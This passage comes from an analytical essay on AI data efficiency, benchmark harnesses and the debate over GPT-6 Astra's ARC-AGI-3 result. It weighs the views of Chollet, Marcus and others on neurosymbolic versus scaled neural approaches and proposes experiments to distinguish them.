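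Evolution is harder to account for, because one could say that its more than half a billion years of selection among brains were humanity's training run. But a newborn gets the results mainly through the genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is under 0.8 billion bytes for the whole body, including the brain. Chollet's ratio counts innate knowledge but not the evolutionary trial and error that produced it.

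If we also treat a model's training as inheritance, then it inherits its weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome. A smaller or compressed model would narrow that gap, and file size is only a crude measure of knowledge. Still, the person starts with less whether we count training as experience or as inheritance. Evolution may explain why people learn quickly, but it doesn't remove the difference in data.

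### Does a cost paid once matter?

Suppose a person encounters 100 million words growing up and learns 10,000 skills in a lifetime. That is 10,000 words per skill. To reach the same average, a model trained on 11 trillion words would have to learn about 1.1 billion skills, which is surely more than there are. But training happens once, and millions of people then use the same weights. If we divide by the number of uses instead, the average could fall to 10,000 words per use within days.

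The first calculation is closer to Chollet's ratio, which counts all past experience, while the second is closer to what matters to a customer. ARC Prize defines AGI slightly differently from Chollet's book, as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. This definition covers only how efficiently the system learns its next skill, so a system could meet it after enormous training and still do badly on Chollet's ratio.

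Chollet's own plans also rely on shared learning. He wants AI systems to share a global library of program components, so that any problem "would only need to be solved once" for all of them. If shared experience is acceptable in a library, it is hard to see why it should be an objection to a neural network. He can reply that exact components are easier to reuse than patterns in a network, but that is a claim about how well each method works.

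A system that learns efficiently also has to retain what it learns. A person who works out how to play a game can usually still play it days later, but a model with frozen weights starts again in each new conversation unless some software saves what it worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of Codex, its programming tool, that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. This preserves facts and instructions, but it is not yet clear that notes can replace practice for skills that are hard to put into words.

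### The network or the whole system?

ARC Prize restricts harnesses because a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that people had built a harness for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had solved part of the first game for the model. According to The Decoder, Chollet holds that AGI should need no such task-specific help, since ordinary people manage without it.

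This objection doesn't apply to every harness. OpenAI says its two changes for Astra stay closer to real use and don't target ARC-AGI-3. If so, the same harness works for games its designers never saw, and it can't contain the solutions to them. Using general tools doesn't count against people's intelligence either, as when a mathematician uses paper. But a fair comparison has to give the human players the same tools. ARC Prize points out that its testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so Astra's results in a harness with those tools reflect the model and tools together.

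Marcus accepts that hybrids work but objects to how companies present them. In an interview recounted in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he says that companies now surround their models with conventional programming and that nobody wants to admit it. The column also cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request for an action and the program carries it out.

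That percentage is little evidence of where the skill comes from. A hospital may have far more wiring than surgeons, but its surgical skill comes from the surgeons. According to the column, whose writer builds such systems, the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but has no knowledge of the subject, which the model supplies. He also recalls that until 2025 his team had to write rules for every case, because a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of the task.

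It seems reasonable to credit the whole system with general intelligence if its designers fixed the software before anyone chose the tasks. Testing whether a *network* is generally intelligent requires removing that software. Much of the argument over Astra confuses the claim about the system with the claim about the network.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A commenter on a technology forum, intenex, quotes an OpenAI estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored around 30% in the same harness. A rise from 30% to 99.9% would still be large.

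Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the claim about AGI at a press briefing. Information Age quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond the same way every time. ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

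This is consistent with its earlier position. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra also used actions sparingly, which ARC Prize had not expected, and Chollet had asked for this kind of efficiency. The comparison with the median player is generous to Astra, though, since The Decoder reported in March that the official scores used the second-best of ten players.

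In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was also impressed. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, which he has recommended for nearly a decade. His main objection is that nobody knows how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work. He also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and that enthusiasts could try it early but sceptics could not.

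Marcus is right about robustness, and Astra's notes support his view that symbols are useful for reasoning. But no engineer wrote the notation for Astra, and OpenAI attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. If the symbols came out of that training, they are evidence against building them in by hand.

Under OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a claim to have reached it needs evidence about work, and EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result on GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks. OpenAI did report results on other professional tests, including AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4%, and an internal set of data science tasks, where it scored 40.9%. Without human scores, we can't tell whether people would do better. Still, Astra is closer to passing Chollet's kind of test than OpenAI's, the opposite of what critics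 of deep learning used to expect.

The argument soon became less careful, when Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. It points out that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but then argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because a standard that changes after the results are known can't settle whether AGI has arrived.

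### Has Chollet changed his mind?

Chollet has changed his view of some systems and of how fast the field is moving. In his book, he says that o3 was the first AI model to show signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", and he attributes this to test-time adaptation. After Astra's release, he reportedly wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated, although that quotation is second-hand, from the forum comment by intenex.

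He has shown no sign of dropping his definition or his criticism of gradient descent. He reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before it was published, and his laboratory, Ndea, is still pursuing an alternative. According to The Decoder, the planned system would add new abstractions to its library as it solved problems and get better at assembling solutions. His position has become harder to test because a long chain of thought by a frozen network now counts as adaptation. He still predicts that a symbolic learner could reach the same results with much less training data, but Ndea hasn't yet published such a result.

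### Will gradient descent be enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one version of the case for gradient descent in February 2026. Looking back at a hypothesis he formed in 2017, he said that clever new methods don't matter much compared with computing power, data and the length of training. On this view, if a model lacks an ability, that is usually a reason to train it more, or on more varied data.

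Brockman addressed inefficiency more specifically when he told an interviewer that better pre-training makes every later step easier, because a more capable model "needs to make fewer mistakes" when it learns from its own attempts. If he is right, training on more data helps a model learn faster later, as well as giving it more knowledge. The progress on ARC-AGI-3 fits this, but OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. Both men run companies that depend on the answer, and neither says when more training would stop helping.

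Gary Marcus argues that reasoning and planning need explicit symbols, and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law did. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*).

Marcus's evidence in 2026 included a Tufts University study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of pieces between pegs without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports that a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner solved the three-piece version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. The hybrid also solved the four-piece version, which it hadn't practised, 78% of the time, while the neural models never solved it. The hybrid used nearly 100 times less energy.

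The planner gave the hybrid a large advantage, since planning is most of the puzzle. The longer version also gives a robot more chances to fumble a move. Three pieces take seven moves and four take 15, so a robot that succeeds 34% of the time with three pieces should succeed only about 10% of the time with four, even if it knows the rule perfectly. The study is good evidence that a robot should use a planner when one exists, but weak evidence that a network can't learn to plan.

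Case and Danger give a cheaper demonstration in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, to find the shortest description of each puzzle. They report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra on the same benchmark. Case and Danger got their best score, 31.53%, by combining AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and they don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

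### Three misconceptions about hybrids

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, November 2026), a paper that grew out of a French workshop, discusses three mistaken objections to it.

Gradient descent can train a network attached to rules that have no slope. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 4, and the only label is their sum, 7. It gives the first image a 60% chance of being 3 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second a 50% chance of being 4 and a 50% chance of being 9. Only 3 + 4 makes 7, so the probability of a correct sum is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Raising the 60% to 70% would raise that probability to 0.35. Gradient descent can therefore improve the network's digit predictions without changing or differentiating the rule for addition.

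The symbols also don't have to be independent of each other. Some systems assume they are for convenience, but others can represent, say, that rain makes a wet road more likely. Finally, Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that these methods can't scale. Exact calculation can become impractically slow, but approximations have worked for proteins with thousands of interacting amino acids.

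This removes some reasons to dismiss hybrids, but it doesn't show that general intelligence needs them. In the digit example, someone supplied the addition rule, so gradient descent only had to train the network to read the digits. Ndea is trying to solve the harder problem of finding new rules. Marra and colleagues only hypothesise that hybrids need less data.

They also give an example of how a hybrid can go wrong. A network is given three images of digits and must label them so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule without learning anything about digits by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

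### Measurements that would separate the views

The most useful test would measure how many examples a system needs to learn rules invented after its training ended, since a new puzzle can still use an old rule. Experimenters should draw the rules at random from a small programming language and include pairs of rules of equal length, one familiar and one strange. If Chollet is right about familiarity, models will need many more examples to learn the strange rules. If models build new procedures, the number of examples they need should depend more on a rule's length than on its familiarity.

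Such a test has a lower limit on the number of examples needed. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and each example has a yes-or-no answer, no learner can reliably identify the rule from fewer than ten. We could then measure how many examples a model, a program search and a group of people each need, and compare the results with that limit. The experimenters would have to publish every operation the program search started with, because it should get credit for needing few examples but not for undisclosed primitives.

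Testing Brockman's argument requires a different experiment. A laboratory could train a series of models on increasing amounts of the same data and test each one on the strange rules. If models with more training need fewer examples to learn those rules, then training has improved their ability to learn. If the extra training helps only with familiar rules, it has mostly widened their coverage. Companies already train models in a range of sizes, but outsiders can't run this test because they don't know what was in the data.

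The same rules could also test the other disputed points. Running each model alone and then with a harness fixed in advance would show how much the harness contributes. Testing each model again a week later, without the original examples, would show whether it had kept the skill. If Ndea's symbolic learner matched a language model after training on 100 million words, that would be much stronger evidence for Chollet's view than another puzzle that current models can't solve.
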